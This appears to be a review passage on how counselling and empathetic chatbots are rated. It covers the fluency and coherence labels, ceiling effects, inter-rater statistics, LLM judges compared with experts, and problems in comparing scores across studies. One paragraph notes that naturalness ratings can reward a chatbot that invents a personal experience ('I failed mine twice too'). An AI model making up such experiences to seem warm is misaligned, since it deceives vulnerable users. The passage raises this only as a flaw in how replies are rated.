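A natural reply is one a person could plausibly have written. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, define naturalness in much the same way. They distinguish it from "humanness", which they think describes the chatbot more than any single reply.

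Natural writing differs from correct writing, as the two invented replies above show. The text-message reply sounds like a friend despite breaking several rules, while the one about the examination follows every rule but sounds like an official letter.

This difference may have affected the ratings in Wang and colleagues' test of Emily. Their evaluator gave Blender's replies an average of 4.84 for fluency and human-written replies 4.76. They suggest that the human replies lost marks for the unconventional English people use in text messages. A gap of 0.08 from one evaluator could easily be chance, but if their explanation is right, the human replies scored lower partly because they were written the way people normally text.

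Ratings of naturalness also depend on how many replies a rater reads. Zhao and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often restated the user's emotion before adding information, which they thought could bore users, but a rater who sees only one reply can't notice this pattern.

A counselling chatbot's most human reply may be an invented experience, which Concannon and Tomalin want raters to mark down. A study that rates human-likeness but not honesty may reward a reply such as "I failed mine twice too, and nobody at work remembers now", because it sounds warm and natural.

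### An audit of 105 chatbot papers

Liang and Li found similar confusion in research on general chatbots. They searched six language-technology conferences from 2016 to 2020 for papers on chatbots designed for open conversation rather than a specific task, such as booking a restaurant. They kept 105 that reported human evaluation and named the qualities rated, 75 of them from 2019 or 2020.

The papers used more than 27 labels between them, and few used exactly the same set. Liang and Li sorted the labels into seven groups according to their definitions:

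| What the group covers | Labels, with the number of papers |
|---|---|
| Quality of the writing | Fluency (34), grammaticality (8), correctness (3), understandable (3), readability (2) |
| Flow of the dialogue | Relevance (29), coherence (18), consistency (11), sensibleness (6), listening (2), maintaining context (1), logic (1) |
| Detail | Informativeness (26), diversity (14), specificity (3), proactivity (2), flexible (1) |
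| General opinion | Overall quality (40), appropriateness (12), naturalness (7), humanness (5), adequacy (1) |
| Experience of the chatbot | Engagingness (11), interestingness (9) |
| Emotion | Empathy (6), emotion (3) |
| Other | Rare labels, such as inquisitiveness (4) |

Appropriateness is in a different group from relevance, although the EmpatheticDialogues question put them together. Naturalness is also in a different group from fluency.

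Liang and Li's main criticism is that many papers misuse their labels. They judged that nearly half the uses of "fluency" meant grammaticality or naturalness, and that half the uses of "coherence" meant relevance, consistency or continuing the conversation sensibly. Some papers gave no clear definitions.

They quote 20 definitions of fluency from chatbot papers, which support the claim that definitions vary. Eleven mention grammar, and six mention how natural, native or human the language seems. One team called its rating fluency but asked how likely it was that a human had written the reply.

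"Misuse" may be too strong a word for treating fluency as correct grammar, since by Liang and Li's own summary, chatbot papers normally use the term that way. Liang and Li took their standard partly from dictionaries and education research, where fluency means expressing oneself with ease and small mistakes don't matter. They admit that this definition describes a speaker and is a poor fit for ratings of single replies.

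The charge is also weak for coherence, because Liang and Li accept two meanings of the word. "Local coherence" is how well a reply connects with its context, which they say is the same as relevance. "Global coherence" is how logically all the sentences fit together. A paper that used coherence to mean relevance was therefore using a meaning they accept. Their evidence still shows that readers can't rely on the label alone to know what was rated, even if no author made a mistake.

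The survey stops in 2020, before chatbots based on current LLMs, so its percentages describe past practice. Yang and colleagues' 2026 study of text generation is much larger, but it can't update those percentages because it sorted labels by name rather than by definition.

Nine of the ten definitions of fluency above date from 2021 or later. *CheerBots* covers only grammar, *An Iterative Associative Memory Model for Empathetic Response Generation* covers naturalness, and Zhao and colleagues' definition covers coherence. Nine hand-picked studies can't show how common such definitions are, but definitions clearly still varied after the survey.

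Human raters don't always get as much guidance as some LLM judges do. Kartáč and colleagues, for example, put a definition of the quality being rated into every prompt and tell the model to consider nothing else, because LLMs are known to confuse one quality with another.

### The ceiling effect

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the top of a scale that it can no longer measure improvement. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, the human-written replies averaged 4.76 for fluency, 4.51 for relevance and 4.05 for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5.

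If raters give whole-number scores, an average above 4 also shows how many top scores there must have been. Suppose a share *f* of the replies gets a 5. The rest can get at most a 4, so

average ≤ 5*f* + 4(1 − *f*) = 4 + *f*

and therefore *f* is at least the average minus 4. At least 76% of the human replies must have got a 5 for fluency, and at least 51% a 5 for relevance. For empathy the minimum is only 5%. A chatbot that wrote perfect English every time could beat the human average for fluency by no more than 0.24. On empathy it could gain 0.95.

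The next table shows how much higher human replies were rated than those of some of the best chatbots in three older studies. The row for Rashkin and colleagues uses the system that scored highest on all three qualities in their main comparison.

| Study and chatbot | Human lead on empathy | Human lead on relevance | Human lead on fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, BERT-based system | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
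| Chen and colleagues, EmpHi | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Wang and colleagues, Emily | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Wang and colleagues, Blender | 0.09 | 0.52 | −0.08 |

In every row, relevance has the largest gap and fluency the smallest. This is a little surprising, since these systems were meant to show empathy, and relevance can look like a routine check. The chatbots seem to have learned to sound sympathetic before they learned to respond to what the person had said.

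A fluent reply can still be a poor one, as one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples shows. Someone writes that a person came to their door with a gun, and one system replies, "I'm glad to hear that." Of the four systems from its group in the main comparison, this one had the highest fluency score, 4.41, but its relevance score was 3.12. Across all the chatbots in that comparison, fluency ranged from 3.89 to 4.65 and relevance from 2.21 to 3.98.

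Scores well below the maximum can also fail to separate chatbots. In *E-CORE*, eight chatbots scored between 3.76 and 3.94 for fluency, a narrower range than for relevance (3.32 to 4.00) or empathy (3.14 to 4.08). The requirement to be human-like may have kept fluency scores away from 5. A stricter top level leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't separate chatbots that write about equally well.

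Pairwise comparisons have no ceiling, but the same problem appears as ties. When students in Zheng and colleagues' study compared two versions of a chatbot, 40% of the fluency comparisons were ties, versus 10% to 27% for each of the other four ESConv questions.

All these chatbots are from 2023 or earlier, and the evidence about newer ones is more indirect. The decline in fluency ratings that Yang and colleagues found is one sign that newer chatbots have reached the top of the scale. Another is the MentalBench conversation in which all ten replies got a 5 for understanding, which sounds much harder to achieve than good grammar.

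Relevance ratings have probably reached the top of the scale too if relevance only means that a reply stays on topic, because current LLMs rarely change the subject for no reason. Ratings of relevance to a person's situation should have more room to improve, because a chatbot may know little about that situation.

### Where the labels are still useful

Fluency is still worth rating when a chatbot may not be able to write well, as in a language with little text for a model to learn from. In *Empathetic BERT2BERT Conversational Model*, 85 native Arabic speakers rated three chatbots, and the one named in the title scored far higher than the other two. The study is from 2021, so it is weak evidence about Arabic chatbots today, but chatbots may still write poorly in smaller languages.

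The study also shows why researchers can't simply translate the English question. Its raters judged only how understandable the replies were, yet the paper concludes that the best chatbot kept to "linguistic correctness". In Arabic, a reply can be clear and still address a woman with the forms used for a man. A rating of understandability would not capture that error, which could make a comforting message feel meant for someone else.

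Fluency ratings can also distinguish between small models. Chen and colleagues compared four chatbots with between 11 and 21 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Today's LLMs have billions. The four chatbots' fluency scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.34, almost as wide a spread as their empathy scores (2.68 to 3.48). Fluency also separated Zheng and colleagues' two chatbots, which had 1.4 billion parameters each. The version with extra training on AugESC won 47% of the comparisons and lost 13%, a statistically significant difference; the rest were ties. A clinic that runs a small model on its own computers to keep conversations private would want to know whether the model's replies are clear.

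For coherence, the best argument is long dialogues. The ESConv and AugESC dialogues average 29 and 27 messages, and Zheng and colleagues' students rated them whole. The students' scores for informativeness, understanding and helpfulness didn't differ significantly between human-written and generated dialogues. Those for coherence and consistency did:

| Quality, scored 0–3 | Human-written (ESConv) | Generated (AugESC) |
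|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.42 | 2.19 |
| Consistency | 2.56 | 2.34 |

Zheng and colleagues think the generated dialogues drifted off topic because the seekers gave too little detail about their problems, leaving the supporter to keep the conversation going with questions and suggestions. The same could happen with a real seeker who gives very short answers. The contradictions are less likely with real seekers, because most were in what the generated seekers said, and a real person is unlikely to forget details such as their dog's age.

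The clearest example comes from a pair of BlenderBot models that played the seeker and the supporter. The seeker, who thinks someone followed her home, mentions a friend who doesn't want to get involved. A few messages later the supporter asks, "Do you think she will get involved in a different town?" The sentence is grammatical and refers to the right friend, but a rater would have to read the conversation to see that the question makes no sense. The dialogues from this pair averaged 1.90 for coherence, the lowest score of the five sources.

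## How far raters agree, and whether they tell the qualities apart

Experts who rate counselling replies agree closely in some studies and barely in others. LLM judges often rank chatbots in roughly the same order as experts do, but they tend to give higher scores, and models tested in 2026 still do. Rating more qualities doesn't always add information, because a rater's general impression of a reply can affect every score.

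### What each kind of rater can see

| Rater | Well placed to judge | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Person seeking support | Whether a reply brought relief and fitted their situation | Poor advice, or unjustified agreement with their own view |
| Crowd worker | How a reply comes across to an ordinary reader | What the seeker felt, and clinical risks |
| Student | Much the same as a crowd worker, with more background if they study psychology | What people learn from working with clients |
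| Clinician | Risks, advice that comes too early, missed chances to explore | Whether the seeker felt better |
| LLM judge | Plain features of the text, across thousands of replies | Stilted wording, and some problems that experts notice |

People who play a seeker for a study are somewhere between real seekers and outside readers. A student who brings a real problem can report relief they felt, but someone acting out a written scenario has to imagine it.

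*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 100 mental health professionals in the United States. Their scores for empathy and factual consistency differed significantly with years of experience, and the half who spent longer on the task marked more sentences as medical advice.

### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, but some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

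kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between raters means less when they say yes to almost every reply, because they would often agree by chance. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 replies is empathetic, and they agree on 84. If each says yes to half the replies, chance agreement is 50% and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.68. If each says yes to 90 replies, chance agreement is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and kappa is only 0.11.

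For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In the quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. Krippendorff's alpha also compares actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with more than two raters and with missing scores.

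The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. Badawi and colleagues use two versions. For *n* replies and *k* raters, they are

consistency = (R − E) ÷ (R + (k − 1)E)

absolute agreement = (R − E) ÷ (R + (k − 1)E + k(C − E) ÷ n)

R reflects how much the replies differ in their average scores, C reflects how much the raters differ in theirs, and E is the variation that neither explains. (Statisticians call these quantities mean squares.) In this invented example, two raters rank four replies identically, but one always scores a point higher:

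| Reply to the woman who failed her test | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. You must be failing at work too." | 1 | 2 |
| "You could tell one friendly colleague first." | 2 | 3 |
| "I'm so sorry. Failing twice must sting." | 3 | 4 |
| "That sounds humiliating. What are you dreading most about tomorrow?" | 4 | 5 |

Here R is 3.33, C is 2 and E is 0. Consistency is 1, while absolute agreement is 3.33 ÷ (3.33 + 2 × 2 ÷ 4), or 0.77. Someone can rely on either rater to choose the best reply, but not to determine whether a reply deserves a 4, because the answer depends on who scored it.

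The same one-point gap lowers absolute agreement more when the replies are similar. If rater A gave 3, 3, 4 and 4, and rater B gave 4, 4, 5 and 5, absolute agreement would fall to 0.40. Consistency also falls when replies differ little. With two raters and E at 0.1, it is 0.90 if R is 2, but 0.33 if R is 0.2. A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters judged badly or that the replies hardly differed.

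### How well experts agree with each other

CounselBench has some of the highest agreement among raters. Li and colleagues took 100 real questions from CounselChat, a site where therapists answer the public, and paired each with the top-voted answer from a therapist and one answer each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each question, five professionals rated all four answers without knowing who wrote them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for empathy, 0.82 for both overall quality and specificity, 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.72 for toxicity.

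*StoryMI* had two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rate 120 simulated dialogues in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Weighted kappa was 0.51 across six qualities. It was highest, at 0.79, for adherence to the method, perhaps because motivational interviewing has fairly explicit rules for counsellors.

Experts agreed far less in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen counselling experts rated 18 Japanese-language sessions in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 for empathy, partnership, encouraging talk of change and overall quality, and 0.03 for softening "sustain talk", which is what clients say in favour of staying as they are.

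The statistics differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to need explaining. CounselBench's answers varied widely in quality, with average overall scores from 2.60 for the therapists to 4.29 for Llama. Its raters also judged single answers, which are easier to take in than a session of ten exchanges. Kiuchi and colleagues chose not to train their experts to interpret the scales the same way. The result for sustain talk probably has a simpler cause, since the AI clients were so compliant that the counsellor had almost no resistance to soften.

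Averaging over several experts makes up for a lot of disagreement. If one expert's ICC is *r*, the ICC for the average of *m* experts is

*m r* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If a single expert's ratings have an ICC of 0.20 to 0.26, the average of two experts' ratings would have an ICC of only 0.33 to 0.41, and the average of nine would have one of 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues report 0.79 to 0.84 for the average, which is the range expected when all 15 experts' ratings are averaged. But only eight to ten experts scored each session, so the figures for nine are closer to the reliability of the averages they used.

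Not every study lets readers check how far its raters agreed. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) had nine LLMs each reply to the same 500 conversations. Two raters with psychiatric training scored the 4,500 replies on six qualities, without knowing which model had written each one. The main results give the raters' combined scores but no agreement statistic. The raters were also co-authors of the paper, so they may have shared an understanding of the labels that another team wouldn't have.

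### MentalAlign-70k: LLM judges against experts

Badawi and colleagues compared experts with LLM judges on part of the MentalBench collection. The comparison covers 1,000 conversations with ten replies each, scored on seven qualities. They call it MentalAlign-70k, after the 70,000 scores per judge. Three experts with psychiatric training provided the human scores. The LLM judges were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

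For each quality, the team averaged each reply source's scores over all 1,000 conversations. They left out a judge's scores for its own replies, or for a closely related model's, so each ICC compares nine pairs of averages. The table gives the range across the four LLM judges. Badawi and colleagues call an ICC below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent.

| Quality | Consistency with experts | Absolute agreement | LLM average minus expert average |
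|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

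The empathy ratings resemble the invented example with the four replies. The LLM judges ranked the sources in much the same order as the experts, but scored them well over half a point higher. A developer could use such a judge to choose between two chatbots that differ clearly, but shouldn't report the judge's score of 4.7 as an expert rating.

Relevance and safety have the weakest agreement. Badawi and colleagues suggest that LLMs may lack the expertise to judge them, but the bunching of scores near the top is probably part of the cause. The experts' averages for relevance and understanding never differed by more than 0.02 for any of the nine LLMs, so the experts' scores can hardly explain why o4-mini's consistency with them was 0.34 for relevance and 0.87 for understanding. o4-mini's own relevance scores averaged 4.92 out of 5, a clear ceiling effect.

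Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest absolute agreement on both relevance (0.74) and safety (0.60). Badawi and colleagues' text gives a range of 0.12 to 0.28 for these two qualities, which excludes Claude's values.

All these figures are uncertain because they rest on only nine averages. To estimate the uncertainty, the team repeatedly drew nine sources at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ICC each time. The resulting 95% interval for GPT-4o's consistency on empathy runs from 0.33 to 0.89, or from poor to good. Gemini's interval for relevance runs from 0.01 to 0.77. Claude's interval for informativeness is much narrower, from 0.83 to 0.97. The study would need more chatbots to reduce the uncertainty, since each average already covers 1,000 conversations and adding more would barely help.

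The human-written replies may also have a large influence on the ICC. Badawi and colleagues' table of expert scores covers only the nine LLMs, but their averages for each judge include the human replies. Together, these figures imply that the human replies averaged about 2.1 for guidance and 2.8 for empathy, well below every LLM. If an LLM judge also gave the human replies low scores, that alone could produce a high ICC. It would also help explain the wide intervals for empathy, because about a third of the random draws would contain no human replies.

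Scores can also agree closely on average but differ widely on single replies. For informativeness, Claude's consistency was 0.92 and its average was only 0.10 below the experts'. But the average squared difference between its scores and theirs was 0.83, which seems to be calculated from individual replies. The square root is 0.91, so Claude was typically off by nearly a point on a single reply.

The expert scores also have limits. The experts spent five to ten minutes on each conversation and its ten replies, or roughly four to nine seconds per score, including the reading. The reported total of 80 to 170 hours is about what one person would need for all 1,000 conversations, so the three experts may have divided them up. The main results don't include a measure of how well the three agreed with each other, which makes it hard to know how much agreement to expect from an LLM.

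### Other tests of LLM judges, including newer models

The four LLM judges in MentalAlign-70k date from 2024 and 2025. CounselBench tested a partly newer set, including GPT-5, and most of those judges also scored replies higher than the experts did. All of them gave every source the lowest toxicity score, and most found none of the toxic or incorrect sentences that at least two professionals had marked.

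Li and colleagues also report that every judge except GPT-5 ranked the sources differently from the experts. In one of their examples, the judges preferred Gemini to GPT-4 on overall quality, whereas the experts put GPT-4 first. The experts' averages were almost equal, though, at 3.28 and 3.26, so this example is weak evidence of disagreement.

*StoryMI* shows a clearer failure on naturalness. The experts gave dialogues written by GPT-5-Nano an average of 3.20 for naturalness, while GPT-5-Nano, acting as the judge, gave them 4.39. A second judge from another company, GLM-5, gave them 4.81, so the gap wasn't simply a model favouring its own work. Across the 120 dialogues that the experts rated, the correlation with the experts' naturalness scores was only 0.01 for GPT-5-Nano and 0.17 for GLM-5.

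The LLM judges did better on progress, which is whether a dialogue moved towards a resolution. GPT-5-Nano's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 and GLM-5's at 0.54. Progress is fairly easy to see in a transcript, while stilted wording is a matter of tone. But good agreement between experts doesn't guarantee that an LLM will agree with them. The two experts agreed most on adherence to motivational interviewing, yet the judges' scores correlated with theirs at only 0.11 and 0.17.

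Kiuchi and colleagues had four models from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) each score the 18 sessions three times. The table compares the models' average scores with the expert panel's on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the average size of the gap across all five qualities, whether the model scored above or below the panel.

| LLM judge | Overall quality | Softening sustain talk | Average gap |
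|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +1.53 | +1.18 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.93 | +1.50 | 1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.17 | +0.93 | 0.60 |
| Fable 5 | +1.37 | +0.99 | 0.76 |

The judges rated empathy roughly 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than the experts did. Claude Opus 4.8 came within a tenth of a point of the experts on partnership and on encouraging talk of change, so the gap between the newer judges and the experts varies by quality. The judges' written reasons suggest why their overall scores were so high. They often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick movement towards a plan, while the experts complained about directive counselling and shallow reflection of feelings.

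Kiuchi and colleagues also checked whether each judge repeated its own scores. The ICC for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the judge and the quality. A judge can consistently score too high, so repeating a test doesn't show that its scores are right.

These results can't show whether LLM judges have become more or less generous since MentalAlign-70k, because the language, text length and qualities rated all differ, and 18 sessions is a small sample. They do show that newer models can't be assumed to score counselling the way experts do.

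### Why human replies can lose

In *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025), Bai, Chen and colleagues found that raters preferred LLM replies to those of human supporters. The researchers took 25 unfinished ESConv conversations and collected six possible next replies for each, from the original human supporter, two LLMs and three smaller trained models. Six raters with backgrounds in psychology scored the 150 replies from 1 to 7 on the ESConv labels.

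| Label | Human supporter | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5.24 | 5.78 | 6.08 |
| Identification | 4.76 | 5.54 | 6.06 |
| Comforting | 4.38 | 5.44 | 5.70 |
| Suggestion | 4.00 | 4.78 | 5.30 |
| Overall | 4.42 | 5.28 | 5.60 |

Bai and colleagues write that the LLMs significantly outperformed the human supporters on all five labels. Their table of significance tests supports this for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o was also ahead on all five, but its lead was significant only for identification, comforting and overall preference.

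The raters said they tended to give higher scores to replies that looked long and comprehensive, as LLM replies often do. Bai and colleagues therefore warn that rating replies in isolation may overestimate how well LLMs give support. They recommend testing whole conversations or live chats, with trained counsellors among the raters.

The warning is serious because a good conversation doesn't need every reply to be complete. After the woman says she failed her test, she may need to be asked, "What's bothering you most about it?" Raters who see only that reply will find no comfort or suggestion in it. They will give high scores on every label to an LLM reply that names her feelings, reassures her and proposes two next steps, even if she would have preferred the question.

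The low scores for human replies in MentalAlign-70k and CounselBench may partly have the same cause, since raters in both studies also judged single replies. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the therapists on CounselChat knew they were writing one public answer, and the professionals often criticised those answers for sweeping judgements or a dismissive tone. The LLMs may have written better answers to those questions.

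### Halo effects and overlapping qualities

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences scores for particular qualities. Someone who likes the reply "That sounds humiliating" may give it a 5 for empathy, then a 5 for relevance and helpfulness without thinking much about either. When raters do this, their scores for the three qualities will be correlated.

Ratings of different qualities can correlate without a halo effect. Some chatbots may be better than others at several things at once. The definitions may also overlap, so that a rater who follows them carefully has to credit the same sentence under two qualities.

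Badawi and colleagues' expert averages for the nine LLMs make it possible to calculate how closely the seven MentalBench qualities are related:

| | Informativeness | Relevance | Safety | Empathy | Helpfulness | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Informativeness | | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Relevance | | | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
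| Safety | | | | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Empathy | | | | | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Helpfulness | | | | | | 0.94 |

All 21 correlations between the qualities are above 0.8. Empathy correlates least with the others, but only by a small margin. Relevance and understanding measure almost the same thing, despite their different definitions, so either could be dropped without loss when ranking these nine chatbots.

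Scores for individual replies give a better test than averages, and the six-quality study allows a rough estimate. Badawi, Laskar and colleagues give the standard deviation for each quality and for the overall score. If a reply's six scores rose and fell together, their average would vary about as much as a single score does. If they were unrelated, high and low scores would partly cancel out and the average would vary much less. Assuming that the overall score is each reply's average, the typical correlation between two qualities is

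(36S² − Q) ÷ (T² − Q)

where S is the standard deviation of the overall score, T is the sum of the six qualities' standard deviations, and Q is the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o, S is 0.26, T is 2.69 and Q is 1.52, which gives about 0.16. For seven of the nine LLMs the result is between 0.08 and 0.33.

Qwen-2.5 is very different, at about 0.80. It sometimes failed to produce a coherent reply, and about 10% of its replies scored 3 or lower even for safety, where most models almost never scored that low. An incoherent reply gets a low score on every quality, so including such replies makes the qualities look almost interchangeable. They look much more separate when a rater compares competent replies.

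The low correlations suggest that the raters told the qualities apart, but don't prove it. Careless scoring also weakens correlations, as does a ceiling effect, where most scores are close to the maximum. GPT-4o averaged 4.99 for safety and 4.98 for interpretation, and scores that vary so little can't correlate strongly with other scores.

The grouping of the labels should also be treated with caution, because the averages differ more between individual labels than between the two groups. Badawi, Laskar and colleagues conclude that LLMs are reliable on cognitive qualities but weaker on emotional ones. By their own averages, however, the three cognitive qualities (guidance, informativeness and safety) have a mean of 4.27 and the three emotional ones (empathy, helpfulness and interpretation) a mean of 4.31. Guidance has the lowest average of the six, and interpretation has the second highest.

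The ratings collected by Bai and colleagues overlap too. The six sources come out in the same order on fluency, identification, comforting and overall preference. Only the order for suggestion differs, with the human supporters one place higher. A general preference for fuller replies could produce this pattern, but so could real differences in quality.

### Testing whether a label adds anything

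Researchers can test directly whether a label contributes information that the others don't. *Don’t Forget Your ABC’s* (2022) did so for general chatbots. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, about 30 messages each, and rated their quality. Paid annotators then judged the same conversations by four methods:

- scoring the whole dialogue from 1 to 5 on each quality
- scoring every chatbot message from 1 to 5
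- choosing the better of two dialogues on each quality
- marking whether each message shows a particular behaviour, such as contradicting itself or reacting badly to someone's emotions

The last method is ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation). Annotators practised on three example conversations, saw corrections, and could take part only if they made few mistakes on the third.

To test for overlap, the researchers used all the labels within one method to predict the students' quality ratings, then removed labels one at a time. If the prediction stays equally good without a label, the remaining ones already contain its information. Labels for whole dialogues were the least distinct, whether annotators scored each dialogue or chose between two. Most of the behaviours closely related to quality added information that the other labels lacked, and so did many of the scores for single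 messages.

Annotators also generally agreed more on the behaviours, and marking them could distinguish chatbots better. Marking messages that lacked empathy revealed a significant difference in five of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots. Scoring emotional understanding for the whole dialogue revealed significant differences in three pairs, and choosing between two dialogues revealed none.

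Rating the final set of behaviours took a median of 15.2 minutes per dialogue, compared with 2.8 minutes for scoring the whole dialogue on eight qualities. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* still recommends whole-dialogue scores as a quick and robust measure of overall quality, with behaviours added to find specific strengths and weaknesses. The chatbots were from 2021 or earlier and weren't counselling chatbots, so the best set of behaviours for emotional support may be different. But the finding raises doubts about counselling studies in which someone reads a dialogue once and then gives five or six scores.

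LLM judges can confuse qualities even more than people do. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 score news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most of the correlations between its scores for different qualities were clearly higher than those between the human experts' scores. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different quality better than their scores for the same one. When explaining its fluency scores, it also mentioned other qualities, which may help explain the confusion.

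Hu and colleagues designed 18 ways of damaging a text, each aimed at one quality. For example, swapping sentences should reduce coherence, and adding spelling mistakes should reduce grammar. A judge that applies the labels correctly should lower the score for the damaged quality, and for any broader quality that includes it, but leave unrelated scores alone. Even GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, confused some of the qualities.

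The same test would work for counselling. Misspelling "humiliating" should lower a reply's grammar score but not its empathy score. Replacing "That sounds humiliating" with "That sounds exciting" should lower the empathy score and leave the grammar score unchanged.

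## What goes wrong when scores from different studies are compared

Two chatbots can get nearly the same helpfulness score in two studies even though one gives much better advice and the other gives much better comfort. Studies also differ in their scales, baselines, raters and seekers. A reader can correct for some of these differences with arithmetic, but others require rating the replies again or rerunning the chatbots.

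### Two chatbots that look equal

Suppose chatbot P is good at practical advice and chatbot C is good at consoling people. If careful raters judged both chatbots on both qualities, from 1 to 5, they would give these averages:

| Chatbot | Actionable help | Relief of distress |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| C | 2.9 | 4.2 |

One team tests only chatbot P, defines helpfulness as useful suggestions, and reports 4.3. Another team tests only chatbot C, defines helpfulness as relief, and reports 4.2. A reader who compares the two scores will think the chatbots are about equally helpful, but P scores 1.4 points higher than C on useful suggestions and 1.1 points lower on relief. Both definitions are in use. *MentalBench* defines helpfulness as relief, and *EmoHarbor* defines it as content the user can act on.

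A definition that covers both doesn't settle the matter. If a rater gives advice a weight of *w* and relief the rest, the scores are

P = 4.3*w* + 3.1(1 − *w*)

C = 2.9*w* + 4.2(1 − *w*)

The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.44. A rater will put P first if their weight on advice is higher than this, and C first if it is lower. With equal weights, P scores 3.70 and C scores 3.55.

C's score of 4.2 for relief cannot be converted into a score for advice. To get an advice score, someone would have to find C's replies and ask new raters to rate the advice in them.

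### Missing definitions

A reader can spot this problem if both papers print their definitions, but many papers don't. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers on text generation from two decades of specialist conferences. Only 21 of them dealt with replies in a dialogue. The papers evaluated a quality 478 times, under 204 different names. Howcroft and colleagues compared definitions, rater questions and other details, and reduced these names to 71 distinct qualities.

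Authors did not define the rated quality in 279 of the 478 evaluations (58%), did not report the question put to raters in 311 (65%), and did not name the quality in 98 (21%). They used "fluency" for 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities, "coherence" for eight, "naturalness" for six and "informativeness" for four.

The figure of 71 is uncertain because Howcroft and colleagues often disagreed about which quality a paper had rated. When they tested their agreement, Krippendorff's alpha never rose above 0.25. They blame this partly on the lack of clear information in the papers. Even in the final round, they needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper. An ordinary reader, with less time and expertise, is unlikely to be able to tell what a score measured.

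Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) point out in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that differing definitions make it hard to compare results across papers, or to tell whether a new system improves on an old one. If a paper doesn't report the exact question, readers also can't check whether the wording influenced the raters. For example, "How much more fluent is A than B?" suggests that A is more fluent. But precise instructions can be expensive. Under one detailed protocol for finding factual errors, checking a 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30.

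Authors can sometimes supply a missing definition. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, looked for human evaluations that other researchers could repeat. They estimate that only about 5% of human evaluations could be repeated from public information alone. They then emailed authors up to three times and got the details they had asked for on 20 of 116 papers.

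### Different scales and anchors

Different ranges are the easiest problem to correct. A score from 0 to 3 becomes a score from 1 to 5 with

new score = 1 + 4 × old score ÷ 3

Zheng and colleagues' generated dialogues averaged 2.12 for helpfulness on a scale of 0 to 3, which converts to 3.83 on a scale of 1 to 5. The survey *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023) lists differing scales among the reasons statistical comparison is hard, and recommends a general scale. But a shared scale only helps if a given score means the same thing in each study.

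Rashkin and colleagues used an empathy scale from 1 to 5, with 3 labelled "somewhat" and 5 labelled "very much". *StyEmp* (2024) uses the same range but describes what each score means. A reply that is roughly right but generic gets a 3, and a 5 requires something specific to the speaker.

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman who failed her driving test, "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard." Raters using the EmpatheticDialogues scale could reasonably give this a 4 or 5 for showing an understanding of her feelings. *StyEmp* raters should give it a 3, because the reply would suit almost any bad news. No formula can convert one score into the other, because a generic reply and a specific one may both get a 5 on the first scale, but only the specific one could get a 5 on the second.

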